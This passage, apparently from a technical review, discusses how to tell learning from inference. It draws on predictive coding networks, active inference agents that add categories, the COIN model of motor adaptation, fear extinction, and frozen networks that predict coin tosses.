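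| Method | Hidden activity when connections change | Expected sound afterwards | Expected smell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Predictive coding | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger simulations. Both kinds of network give the same output when their weights are the same, so differences in performance come from the learning rule. A 15-layer network learned to classify images faster with predictive coding. Predictive coding also did better when the weights changed after every example, when training alternated between two tasks, and when the meanings of some outputs kept changing.

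They also modelled an experiment in which people chose between two options. One was more likely to pay off, and the better option occasionally switched. Brain imaging suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people lowered their estimate of the chosen option's value and raised their estimate of the other's. A small predictive coding network reproduced this pattern, but a backpropagation network did not. In the predictive coding network, feedback changed the activity of a hidden unit that represented which option was better, and the connections then changed to match.

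By the storage criterion, that first step is inference about a hidden state. It is also part of learning, since the settled activity determines how the connections change. Song and colleagues describe the whole process as a form of variational Bayes that covers both inference and learning. Activity and weights can also change in parallel, in which case the first weight updates match backpropagation and later ones match predictive coding as the activity settles.

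The advantage over backpropagation may be smaller in networks that, like the brain, have many more units per layer than layers. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) studied such networks in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*. They proved that in linear networks, scaled so that training stays stable and the hidden units keep learning, the weight changes made by predictive coding converge to those made by backpropagation as the ratio of depth to width shrinks. (Bogacz also co-wrote the 2024 paper.)

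The one-unit network helps explain why. Settling cut the error in its reading from 2 to 1, because settling divides the error by $1 + w^2$. In the wide networks, the corresponding factor approaches 1, so settling removes almost none of the output error. It therefore makes little difference that the network settles before its connection strengths change.

Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including transformers. However, they trained each network for only 100 steps, and the deepest needed up to 100,000 steps of settling. They note that the cortex has about six layers and thousands of synapses per neuron, which would put it in the range where the methods agree. Their proof does not establish whether other ways of scaling a network would preserve the difference.

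Two other papers from 2026 bear on how the brain might combine the updates. In the experiment behind *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, researchers controlled the activity on both sides of a synapse over two successive 100-millisecond windows. The synapse strengthened if activity rose from the first window to the second, weakened if it fell, and showed no net change if it stayed level. They take this as support for backpropagation in the cortex, but they imposed the activity themselves, so the result can't show whether a whole network settles first. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model with "always-on learning", which has no separate phases for inference and learning.

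After training, the network is no longer given the correct output. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that settling then gives the same output as a single pass through an ordinary network with the same weights. If the weights are frozen, everything the network does from then on counts as inference under the storage criterion, even if its activity comes to encode how a stranger talks.

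## An active inference agent that adds categories to its model

Every learner so far has started with all the hypotheses it needed. The listener knew that the stranger's words began with either "b" or "p", and the one-unit network could change its connection but couldn't add a unit. Some learning seems to add a new category, as when a child who knows only cats and dogs discovers that there are also foxes. On the hypothesis-space criterion, only changes like this are learning, because everything else reweights existing hypotheses. Researchers have built agents that are meant to add categories, but critics dispute whether they do.

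### Counting what each animal looks like

Active inference is the branch of predictive processing that covers action. An active inference agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about outcomes it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. In the discrete version, the hidden states in the agent's model come from a finite list.

Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, simulated an agent that recognises eight animals, four birds and four fish. Each animal is large or small, grey or colourful, and has wings or gills. A hawk, for example, is large and grey with wings, and a sturgeon is large and grey with gills. The agent's generative model is a table in which each column gives the probability of each feature for one animal. To recognise an animal, the agent computes a posterior over the columns. The probabilities in the table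 are parameters, which the agent learns by counting.

Suppose the hawk column has a count of 3 for "large" and 1 for "small", which makes a hawk large with probability 3/4. The agent now sees a large animal and infers that it is a hawk with probability 0.8. It adds 0.8 to the count for "large":

$$\frac{3}{3 + 1} = 0.75 \quad \longrightarrow \quad \frac{3 + 0.8}{3 + 0.8 + 1} \approx 0.79$$

The remaining 0.2 goes to the "large" counts of the other animals the agent might have seen. Researchers call these Dirichlet counts because they define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the probabilities in a column. The ratio of the counts gives the agent's estimate, and their total reflects how sure the agent is. If the counts had been 300 and 100, the same sighting would have moved the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points.

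Expectation-maximisation also counted the stranger's recordings fractionally, but it kept only the resulting averages, while this agent keeps a posterior over its parameters. Laplace's rule for the coin is the same update with starting counts of 1 each for heads and tails.

### Deciding whether to add a column

The agent can also change the structure of its model. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives the general rule, which is to add a state only if the gain in accuracy outweighs any increase in complexity.

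*Supervised structure learning* applies this idea to images of handwritten digits. The agent knows which digit each image shows, but not how many styles people write it in. It starts with one style per digit. For each new image, it compares its current model with one that has an extra style. The comparison depends on variational free energy, on how much the styles reveal about the pixels, and on a prior that each digit has 128 styles. Under this prior, if the agent has found 32 styles of a digit, the next image of that digit has a 3/4 chance of showing a new one. After 2,048 images of each digit, the agent had found about 50 common styles for most digits and some rare ones. It then classified about 96% of 10,000 new images correctly, compared with over 99% for the best methods at the time.

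The paper treats inferring states, learning parameters and selecting a structure as the same process of belief updating at nested timescales, so that "learning becomes a kind of inference". Each level depends on the others. The agent has to average over its uncertainty about the parameters to compare two structures, and it has to infer the states to update the parameters. The paper therefore requires a posterior over parameters and counts ordinary network training only as "learning to infer".

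The requirement makes sense for comparing structures, because an agent can't average over uncertainty that it hasn't stored. As a definition of learning, however, it oddly implies that running a frozen network could count as learning, if the network's activity tracked a posterior over a constant in its context, such as the bias of a coin. Training that network would then be learning to infer.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* argues that the timescales are nested because accurate learning takes more data than perception, and accurate structure learning takes more still. It suggests that brains follow the same order, perhaps storing structure in patterns of connectivity that change even more slowly than connection strengths. In simulations, though, the timescales come from the batch sizes, which programmers choose "for convenience".

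A batch size chosen for convenience doesn't show that two updates differ in kind. If the agent knows which animals it is looking at, it gets the same counts for ten hawks whether it adds them one by one or all together. If it is unsure, the batch size can affect the result, because earlier counts influence later guesses. The digit agent considers a new style after every image, so its levels don't update at different speeds.

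The amount of data required is a better way to separate learning from inference. One look can be enough to identify an animal, but it usually isn't enough to learn how often hawks are large. But this difference depends on the starting counts. The digit agent starts each new column with counts of 1/16, so a single black pixel raises the probability of black at that point from 50% to 94%.

### Spare slots

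Smith and colleagues gave their agent a column for each of the eight animals but left some columns blank as spare slots, which predicted every feature about equally. Suppose that only the sturgeon's column is blank, each known column gives each of its animal's features a probability of 95%, and all eight columns have the same prior probability.

When a sturgeon appears, the hawk column predicts two of its three features correctly, so the combination has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, under that column. Under the blank column, it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. By Bayes' rule, the blank column gets a posterior probability of 47%, while the hawk and the two most similar fish get 17% each. The agent therefore adds 0.47 to the blank column's counts for "large", "grey" and "gills". If those counts started at 1 and the other columns hardly change, the agent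 assigns the next sturgeon to this column with a probability of 60%, and after enough sightings the column comes to represent sturgeons.

In the simulations, the agent reached 100% accuracy on sturgeons after around 50 exposures to a mix of all eight animals. When it had to learn all four birds, it did well in six of eight runs, but in the other two it failed to learn one of the birds, for instance by treating parrots as hawks. The agent also left a spare column unused through 80 sightings of animals it already knew, then filled that column when an unfamiliar animal appeared.

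Smith and colleagues say that the agent first infers that an animal is new and then learns its features. They therefore class the step that looks most like adding a hypothesis as inference. They also acknowledge that the expansion is only "effective", because the agent uses more of its states but the total number never changes.

### More categories than hypotheses

In *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022) object that moving a hypothesis from "spare" to "in use" is "merely a verbal relabeling". In their view, the agent is only estimating parameters in a fixed state space. They also prove that such an agent must fail if the world contains more categories than it has hypotheses.

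In the proof, a hypothesis represents a category if it is the agent's most probable hypothesis for every member of that category. An agent can go wrong in two ways. It conflates ducks and geese if the same hypothesis represents both, so that it treats them as a single category, "gucks". It is blind to a category if no hypothesis represents it. For example, an agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans might take an ostrich for any of them, depending on the distance and the light.

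Suppose this agent lives in a world with all four birds. If none of its three hypotheses represents a particular bird, the agent cannot recognize that bird. If the hypotheses represent every bird, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two birds must share a hypothesis, and the agent conflates them. The same reasoning applies whenever there are more categories than hypotheses.

The proof is valid, but it applies to any system with finitely many hypotheses, including one that has just added a hypothesis. Rutar and colleagues accept that people also conflate and overlook categories, but argue that people eventually correct these errors. A child learns to tell ducks from geese, and an explorer who meets an ostrich makes up a new category for it. They add that evolution could hardly have reserved slots for categories such as "blockchain" or "tweet".

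A defender of spare slots could reply that a slot doesn't need to be reserved for anything in particular, and that a fixed model can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a billion kinds of thing. Smith and colleagues also suggest that people might inherit a number of slots that experience can later modify. The proof shows a limit on how many categories an agent can tell apart, but it doesn't settle whether filling a slot below that limit is learning.

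Rutar and colleagues want models to include what they call "structure learning proper", which is any change from one generative model to another that Bayesian parameter updating alone can't explain. A child adds a variable when she finds out about bacteria and removes one when she stops believing in Santa Claus. A headmaster who discovers the fist bump adds a new value to an existing variable, the kind of greeting. Learners can also merge or split variables and values, or change which variables affect which. Rutar and colleagues suggest conditions that might trigger each change, but leave the question of which ones apply to people for future research.

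### Models with no set number of categories

Bayesian nonparametrics seems to offer what the critics want, because its models don't fix the number of categories in advance. In one common version, after $n$ observations the next one starts a new category with prior probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth animal has a 1 in 10 chance of being a new kind.

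Rutar and colleagues agree that these models can grow, but give two reasons why they aren't enough. As far as they know, the models can't discover new variables or add and remove causal connections. The models also change only to make future observations more probable, whereas people may prefer more informative explanations too. Both seem fair reasons to think the account is incomplete, but adding a category in a nonparametric model could still be a structural change.

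These models raise a harder problem for the hypothesis-space criterion. Before the first animal appears, the prior already gives some probability to there being two kinds of animal, or two hundred. When the program creates a new column, it adds a hypothesis to its memory but only reweights possibilities that the prior already included. The definition of structure learning proper doesn't clearly resolve this. Bayesian updating can explain the growth only if it covers the number of categories, not just the parameters within each one.

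An agent that starts with spare blank columns for new categories and an agent that creates each column when it needs one will make identical predictions until the first agent runs out of columns, provided they give the same prior probability to something new and use the same starting counts. It is hard to see why creating the column later should turn inference into learning.

### Agents whose models do grow

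Active inference researchers have since built agents whose state spaces really expand, including the digit agent, though not necessarily in response to this objection. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with no model and adds parameters and dependencies only when the causes of past observations can't explain a new one.

*Exploring and Learning Structure* (2024) describes a navigation agent that adds states to its model for places it hasn't visited yet, provided it detects no obstacle in the way. The agent has no observations from these places, so it isn't adding the states to explain something it saw. This partly meets the critics' request for models that change for reasons other than explaining observations.

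Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, simulated an agent that collects rewards from four places in a maze, always in the same order. The places change between blocks of trials. The agent stores a separate mapping from the four goals to their locations for each layout. It reuses the old mapping when it meets a familiar layout, and creates a new one when none of its mappings predicts the observations well enough to meet a threshold the researchers set. When layouts recurred, this agent learned faster than one that relearned a single mapping each time.

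Other researchers take the opposite approach. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* starts with a model that is too large and prunes it, so the model never needs to grow.

The complaint that the number of states never changes does not apply to the expanding agents, but some of them still have a maximum. The digit agent's prior assumes 128 styles, so taken literally it assigns zero probability to a 129th. The maze agent uses a truncated Dirichlet process, a nonparametric model with a cap on the number of components. These limits would be easy to raise, but the programmer would still be choosing them.

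### Looking for the difference in people

If parameter learning and structure learning are different processes, it might be possible to tell which one a person is doing. Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning*, looked for signs of the difference in 30 people's predictions and pupil responses. On each of 400 trials, participants saw a square or a diamond, and on half of the trials they also heard a tone. They then predicted whether a striped patch would tilt left or right. For the first 200 trials, each shape was followed by a particular tilt 80% of the time, and the tone was irrelevant. For the last 200, the rule reversed whenever the tone sounded. Participants knew that the rule would change but not how.

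The researchers expected gradual improvement in the first half, as people estimated the parameters of a simple model. They expected a sudden improvement in the second half, once people realised that the tone mattered and added it to their model. They also measured how much pupils widened when the patch appeared, as a sign of how much information people gained from it.

They found the opposite. On trials with a tone, people learned more gradually in the second half than in the first. The accuracy data were about 17,300 times more probable if the two halves differed than if they didn't, and the pupil data were about 930 times more probable. The researchers suggest that people built several models from scratch in the first half and settled on one, which would be structure learning. In the second half, people may have reused one of these models and updated only its parameters.

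This is possible, and the researchers say it needs further testing. But the experiment didn't independently show which kind of learning was happening in which half. If sudden improvement in either half can count as structure learning, the results can't confirm that the two kinds exist. People may have been slower in the second half because they had to keep track of four combinations of shape and tone. Sudden improvement also doesn't require a new structure, because someone who always picks the more likely tilt will switch abruptly when a gradually changing estimate passes 50%. The pupil responses also grew on average during the second half, when the researchers had expected them to shrink.

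### If every hypothesis is there from the start

Under a strict reading of the hypothesis-space criterion, a system whose hypotheses were all fixed in advance can never learn, however much it improves. A frozen network seems to be such a system, because its weights already determine how it will respond to every possible context. A new context can only select among the responses that training made available.

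But the same argument would imply that training isn't learning. A network's design fixes the range of possible weights before training begins, and training only selects among them. The one-unit network's connection could already take any strength, so by this argument the network didn't learn when that strength went from 1 to 1.1. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about people. He argued that if we learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, we must already be able to express the concept to state the hypothesis.

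The strict criterion also excludes ordinary cases of human learning. Memorising a friend's phone number would not count, because the person could already have considered any string of digits. Getting used to an accent would not count either, because the listener's prior covers every offset from the beginning. A criterion that excludes both departs from how psychologists and everyone else use the word "learning".

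A looser version would count a hypothesis as present only once the system can use it to make distinctive predictions. The agent with a blank column then has no sturgeon hypothesis and acquires one by filling the column. This version fits the fox and the ostrich well, although it still leaves out the accent. It would also count a frozen network as learning if the context led its activity to represent a hypothesis it couldn't use before.

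Success on tasks unseen in training is not enough to show this. In another simulation, Smith and colleagues left the parrot's column blank, switched learning off and asked the agent whether a parrot could be seen from a distance. In the agent's model, the answer was yes for whale sharks, which are also large and colourful, and no for the other animals whose columns were filled in. The agent answered correctly on all 20 trials, although its parrot column stayed blank.

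## People adapting their reach to a robot arm's force

Like the agent that answered correctly about parrots, people can improve by using what they already know. Someone who lifts a full kettle, expecting it to be empty, will lift it more smoothly the second time. They have learned that this kettle is full, but nothing new about full kettles in general.

In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) tried to separate this kind of improvement from learning in the usual sense. They define proper learning as creating or updating memories, and apparent learning as a change in how strongly existing memories affect behaviour. In a later review, *Contextual inference in learning and memory*, they explain that they chose the word "apparent" because someone watching only the behaviour could mistake one for the other.

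### A memory for each force

The participants held the handle of a robot arm and reached for a target 12 centimetres away. On some trials the robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, and people learned to push back. To measure this, the researchers sometimes had the robot confine the hand to a straight channel, and recorded how hard the person pressed against its walls. An adaptation score of 1 means the person pushed just hard enough to cancel the usual force, and 0 means they didn't push sideways at all.

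The contextual inference (COIN) model assumes that people divide their experience into situations, each with its own force, and have to work out which one they are in. Heald and colleagues call these situations contexts, in a different sense from a language model's context. COIN runs a Kalman filter for each context, and the filter's current estimate of the force is the memory for that context. The model also keeps a probability for each context, including a new one, and creates a new memory when the new context becomes probable enough.

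Before each reach, COIN averages its memories $m_j$, weighted by the probability $p_j$ of each context:

$$u = \sum_j p_j\, m_j$$

Suppose a person has two memories, +1 for a push to the left and −1 for an equal push to the right. If both contexts have a probability of 0.5, the memories cancel and the person doesn't push sideways. If the probability of the first context rises to 0.9, adaptation becomes

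$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

Neither memory has changed, so this is apparent learning.

Now suppose the robot pushes left with a force of 1.2. Having felt it, the person gives the first context a probability of 0.95. Each memory then takes the usual Kalman step towards the force $y$, multiplied by the new probability $r_j$ of its context. Leaving out forgetting and drift,

$$m_j \;\longrightarrow\; m_j + r_j K\,(y - m_j)$$

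With a gain $K$ of 0.5, the first memory rises from 1 to about 1.10 and the second from −1 to about −0.95. This change in the memories is proper learning, and on its own it would raise adaptation from 0.8 to 0.89. If the person also starts the next reach assigning a probability of 0.95 to the first context, adaptation rises to 0.99. An experimenter would see a single improvement, about half of it from the change in the memories and half from the change in the probability.

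A memory can also change without immediately affecting behaviour, if the person thinks its context is unlikely to come next. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* calls such changes "silent" and notes that they can occur both in COIN and in its own model, which doesn't use probabilities.

### Memories that return

To test for apparent learning, Heald and colleagues needed a change in behaviour that updating memories can't easily explain. They started from a known effect called spontaneous recovery. Eight people reached 50 times with no force, about 125 times with a force to one side, and 15 times with the opposite force, which brought their adaptation back close to zero. They then made 150 reaches in the channel, which prevented sideways errors. For a while they pushed as if the first force had returned.

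The standard explanation is the dual-rate model, which has one memory that learns and forgets quickly and another that learns and forgets slowly. The opposite force drives the fast memory in the new direction until it cancels the slow one. In the channel, the fast memory fades first and stops cancelling the slow one, whose effect reappears in the reach. Both memories always contribute fully to behaviour, so all learning in this model is proper learning.

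COIN instead creates separate memories for the two forces. Most of the earlier trials involved the first force, so in the channel COIN soon assigns the highest probability to that force's context and reuses the first memory.

Both models can produce spontaneous recovery, so Heald and colleagues tested another eight people, replacing the third and fourth channel trials with reaches against the first force. In COIN, these reaches are strong evidence that the first context is back, so its memory should dominate behaviour and then fade slowly. In the dual-rate model, they mainly affect the fast memory, so any recovery should soon disappear. People's adaptation rose sharply and stayed elevated for the rest of the session. The researchers call this evoked recovery.

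They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting settings, $k$ is the number of those settings, and $n$ is the number of data points. A lower score is better, and a model with more settings needs a closer fit to get the same score. COIN had seven settings and the dual-rate model had five.

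The group-level BIC is the sum of the individual BICs in a group. COIN's group-level BIC was lower by 302.6 nats for spontaneous recovery and 394.1 nats for evoked recovery. A nat is a unit based on natural logarithms. Heald and colleagues count a difference of 4.6 nats for one person, or odds of about 10 to 1, as strong evidence. COIN was also the better model for six of the eight people in each group.

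The groups were small, and COIN did not fit every participant best. But the comparison doesn't seem to have been biased towards COIN. When Heald and colleagues generated artificial data from each model, their method usually identified the right one, and its mistakes tended to favour the dual-rate model. The method was less accurate at recovering some of COIN's settings, including how strongly a person expects contexts to persist. The results are therefore better evidence for this type of model than for any particular account of what one participant believed.

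### Updating two memories at once

COIN also predicts that, in proper learning, people who are unsure which context they are in will update several memories at once, each in proportion to the probability of its context.

Heald and colleagues trained 24 people in two contexts, each with its own force direction and its own target, which served as a cue. They then presented single trials that either kept these pairings or combined the cue from one context with the force from the other. Before and after each of these trials, they used the channel to measure the memory for the first context.

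After training, this memory changed most when the cue and the force both belonged to its context, and least when both belonged to the other context. The change was in between when the cue belonged to one context and the force to the other. Before training, the pairing of cue and force made no reliable difference. People therefore seem to have learned which cues and forces went together, and used both to decide how much to update a memory.

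Average updates can look graded even if no individual's updates are, for example if some people followed only the cue and others only the force. Heald and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the two effects came from different people. But each person experienced each combination of cue and force only eight times after training, so a mixture of full updates and no updates might still look like partial updating.

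### States and parameters on both sides

In COIN's mathematics, the distinction between proper and apparent learning doesn't match the distinction between learning and inference, though the two match well in the kettle example. COIN's memories are estimates of forces that can drift, so the forces are hidden states. Updating a memory is therefore inference by the parameter-state criterion, but Heald and colleagues call it proper learning.

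The opposite mismatch appears in savings, the tendency to adapt faster to a force the second time, even after returning to normal in between. Heald and colleagues simulated an earlier savings experiment using the settings they had fitted to their own 40 participants, and COIN reproduced the effect. Adaptation was faster in the second round because COIN now assigned the force a higher probability, not because the Kalman gain was higher or the estimate of the force was better. COIN computes this probability from its estimates of how often one context follows another. These transition probabilities are parameters, so a change in parameters produces the apparent learning.

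There are states and parameters on both sides of the division, so the two criteria are not simply reversed. The identity of the current context is a hidden state, and changes in its probability also produce apparent learning. Each memory has its own parameters, which describe how its force fades and drifts.

Both proper and apparent learning are Bayesian inference in COIN. The model approximates a single posterior over contexts, forces and parameters, and Heald and colleagues write that motor learning "corresponds to online inference" in it. Proper learning changes beliefs about what a context is like, while apparent learning changes beliefs about which context is present or likely to come next.

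This distinction is useful because it predicts when an old skill will return and when someone will have to acquire it again. But the word "apparent" is misleading if it implies that nothing has been learned. A person who discovers that a force is common may still benefit from knowing this after a long break from the force, and that counts as learning by the retention criterion.

Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, simplified COIN by fixing in advance which contexts exist and how often they change. The model could still update its estimate of each force. Even without learning about the contexts or how often they change, it reproduced several more findings, such as the faster and more reliable switching that people show when a perturbation is large. A large perturbation is easier to tell apart from noise, so the model identifies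 the context sooner.

COIN's definitions of apparent and proper learning don't depend on where a system stores its beliefs. Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring the World*, report that the neural basis of contextual inference is still unknown. Lengyel worked on both papers. A frozen network that recognises a familiar task from its prompt would be doing something like apparent learning. If its activity also held an estimate of what a context is like and revised it as evidence came in, the network would meet COIN's definition of proper learning too.

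### What happens to an extinguished fear

Changes in conditioned behavior can likewise be explained by a changed memory or by a changed belief about the situation. A rat that repeatedly gets a shock after a tone learns to freeze when it hears the tone. If the shocks stop, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the rat unlearns the association. But the rat might instead infer that it is in a new situation where tones are harmless, and keep the old association for later.

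In the second account, which Gershman helped develop, animals group their experiences by latent causes, which are unobserved and play much the same role as COIN's contexts. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal infers a new cause when the existing ones fail to predict what is happening. It can then learn one association for the original training and another for extinction.

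An animal doesn't have to be certain which cause is at work. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the example of a trial on which the new cause has a probability of 0.2 and the old one 0.8. If the old cause always produces a shock and the new one never does, the animal should expect a shock with a probability of 0.8. As the new cause becomes more probable, the fear fades, even if the old association remains at full strength.

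This would explain why extinguished fear so often comes back. According to a review by Heald and colleagues, it can return when the animal goes back to where it was trained, when it receives a shock without the tone, or after time has passed. In their terms, forming the memory that the tone is harmless is proper learning, and the later return of fear is largely apparent learning.

The latent-cause account also suggests how to weaken the original memory. If the shocks stop abruptly, the animal has good reason to infer a new cause. If they gradually become rarer, it may keep attributing its experiences to the old cause and revise that association instead. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that fear was less likely to return after shocks had gradually become rarer than after ordinary extinction. Fear did return when shocks instead became more frequent during extinction.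 COIN similarly predicts that people reaching against a force will form a new memory when the force appears suddenly, but not when it builds up slowly.

Latent causes may not explain every kind of extinction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) reports that a procedure called retrospective extinction can erase a memory, and that existing latent-cause models do not account for this. Animals may sometimes unlearn an association and sometimes set it aside, in which case extinction could be proper learning, apparent learning or both.

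### When people don't seem to infer a switch

People do not always use the contexts available to them. In *Hidden State Inference or Continuous Belief Updating during a Dynamic Visuomotor Skill*, Harris and Arthur (2025) had 23 people hit 160 balls each in a virtual squash court. Balls of one colour bounced high 87% of the time, balls of the other colour bounced low 87% of the time, and the colours swapped roles every 20 to 30 trials. The side walls changed colour at each swap, so an attentive player could have switched expectations immediately.

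People look slightly above the place where they expect a ball to bounce, and higher if they expect a higher bounce. Harris and Arthur used where players looked to compare two models of what they expected. One was a hierarchical Gaussian filter that gradually revised its estimate of the current colour rule. The other added a wall-informed belief about the context, which could change the expected rule abruptly.

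The gradual model predicted the players' gaze better than the model with contexts did, with a Bayes factor of about 490 million. But the model with contexts predicted the bounces better, so the players missed information that could have helped them.

Harris and Arthur suggest that the brain may favour smooth updating during fast movements, where mistaking noise for a switch could be harmful. They also suggest that players saw no reason why the colour of a wall should affect a ball. The researchers had told the players only that colours might be relevant. If this second explanation is right, the players may be able to infer contexts but have failed to connect them with the walls.

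The result is a reason not to assume that people always infer switches, but it is weaker evidence against COIN. Harris and Arthur did not test COIN, which averages its memories and so can also change its behaviour gradually. The result also doesn't favour learning over inference, because both of their models estimate hidden states and differ in whether one of those states is a context.

### Tones, lights and prediction errors

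Colours have generally been poor cues for separating memories in reaching experiments too. Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules*, thought timing might be the reason. In their first experiment, 16 people reached for a target as soon as they heard a tone or saw a light. With one cue, the cursor always veered 15 degrees away from the target, whatever the person did, and with the other it went straight to the target. The researchers told people to ignore the cursor, but their reaches still drifted in the direction opposite to its error.

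When the cursor no longer appeared, reaches still shifted about one degree further towards the adapted direction with the first cue than with the second, so the cue itself had come to influence the reach. In a later experiment, the researchers put about a second between the cue and the signal to move, and found no reliable influence. The influence returned when the cue and the signal came at the same time.

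Another experiment paired the cursor error with the tone and light together. People who later responded more strongly to the tone alone responded less strongly to the light alone, with a correlation of −0.72. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts this because the two cues share a single prediction error and so compete. COIN doesn't obviously explain the effect of the one-second delay, because it treats each reach as a single step and doesn't represent the timing within it.

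Even so, Avraham and colleagues describe their account as corresponding to COIN's proper learning, with the cue determining which context applies. They acknowledge that it can't explain savings or spontaneous recovery, and suggest combining it with Bayesian inference. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (Cochran and Cisler, 2019) had already proposed a model of this sort for conditioning. It updates associations by prediction error and uses approximate Bayesian inference to determine which set of associations currently applies.

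### Other explanations of faster relearning

There are also other explanations of savings besides COIN's. Someone who meets a familiar perturbation may remember a deliberate strategy, such as aiming to the left. To exclude such strategies, *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* (Avraham and Ivry, 2025) used a cursor that people could not steer and were told to ignore. People adapted less the second time, which is the opposite of savings. Long practice with an accurate cursor was enough to weaken adaptation to a perturbation that people had not met before.

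Avraham and Ivry conclude that memories of the different kinds of feedback interfere with each other, and that savings in ordinary experiments mostly comes from strategies. This makes it harder to treat savings as one effect with a single cause. But they explain the weaker adaptation by proposing that two memories contribute to each reach. As in apparent learning, behaviour can then change even if the learning rate doesn't.

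In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 artificial networks to control a simulated arm. The networks learned to reach against a force, then without it, and then against it again. By the end of the middle phase, their reaches were within 0.1 millimetres of their original straightness, but the networks still relearned the force faster than they had first learned it. They received no input indicating whether the force was present.

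The first round of training had left a trace in the activity that preceded each reach. When the researchers pushed this activity further in the direction of the trace, the networks made smaller errors when the force returned. Pushing it the other way could eliminate this benefit. The trace persisted because the networks' weights had changed, so by the storage criterion the networks had learned. Shahbazi and colleagues don't claim that savings in people works only this way.

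Their networks show that savings doesn't require an explicit contextual signal, but this doesn't rule out contextual inference. People in the recovery experiments also had no such signal and could recognise a force only by its effect on their hands. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that familiar errors might likewise reactivate what a network learned before. The network would then store the memory by changing its weights and retrieve it through changes in activity.

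## Frozen networks that predict coin tosses and other random sequences

The artificial networks that relearned a force faster the second time did so by changing their weights, but networks can also adapt without changing any weights. Researchers knew this decades before large language models. Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a recurrent network, whose units feed signals back to one another, can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use while its weights stay fixed.

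When the one-unit predictive coding network learned, its connection strength rose from 1 to 1.1. A larger network with fixed connections could instead store the 1 as the activity of an extra unit, sustained by a loop. The fixed connections could compute the same step of 0.1 and add it to that activity. Both networks would then make the same predictions, but by the storage criterion the first would be learning and the second only inferring. So we can't use the storage criterion to identify which algorithm a system is running.

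Whether a network stores a change in its weights or its activity can still tell us something about how long the change is likely to last. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) designed networks whose fixed weights encode a learning algorithm and whose loops of activity store the results. They compare the loops to short-term memory. But activity can outlast the evidence that produced it. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Goedeke, Gilra and Memmesheimer pretrained networks that could then imitate a new pattern with their weights fixed, and keep producing it after the teacher's feedback stopped.

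In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained a recurrent network on many related tasks to find weights that let its activity adapt to a new task of the same kind. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

### Two coins in a bag

Coin tosses make good tasks for such networks, because we can calculate the best possible predictions. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses heads, heads, tails. The probability that it is the first coin is

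$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.128}{0.160} = 0.8$$

and the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose that between tosses there is a probability of 0.1 that the person secretly swaps the coins. If the first coin has a probability of $p$ after one toss, its probability before the next toss is

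$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p)$$

After the same three tosses, the first coin has a probability of about 0.56. The possibility of one more swap lowers this to 0.55, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.53.

It seems natural to say that someone in the first game is learning which coin they have, and that someone in the second is tracking which coin is in use. The parameter-state criterion draws the same distinction, because the coin is a parameter in the first game and a hidden state in the second. The order of the tosses affects the prediction only in the second game, where the coins can be swapped. If the tails had come first, the probability of heads on the next toss would be 0.66 in that game, but still 0.68 in the first.

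### Training that does the work in advance

A program that applies Bayes' rule repeats these calculations for every sequence. A network can be trained to give the same answers without having the rule programmed into it. In each round of training, the computer picks a coin at random, tosses it several times and has the network predict each toss. The network is never given the coin's identity. The loss for each toss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The computer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, resets the network's activity and starts again with a new coin.

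In a million sequences from the game without swaps, about 80,000 begin with heads, heads, tails. About 64,000 of these come from the first coin and 16,000 from the second. The next toss is heads in 51,200 of the first group and 3,200 of the second, or 68% of the 80,000. A network therefore minimises its average loss after heads, heads, tails by predicting heads with a probability of 0.68. It only has to match this frequency in its training data, because the process that generated the data already gave each coin the right share of the sequences.

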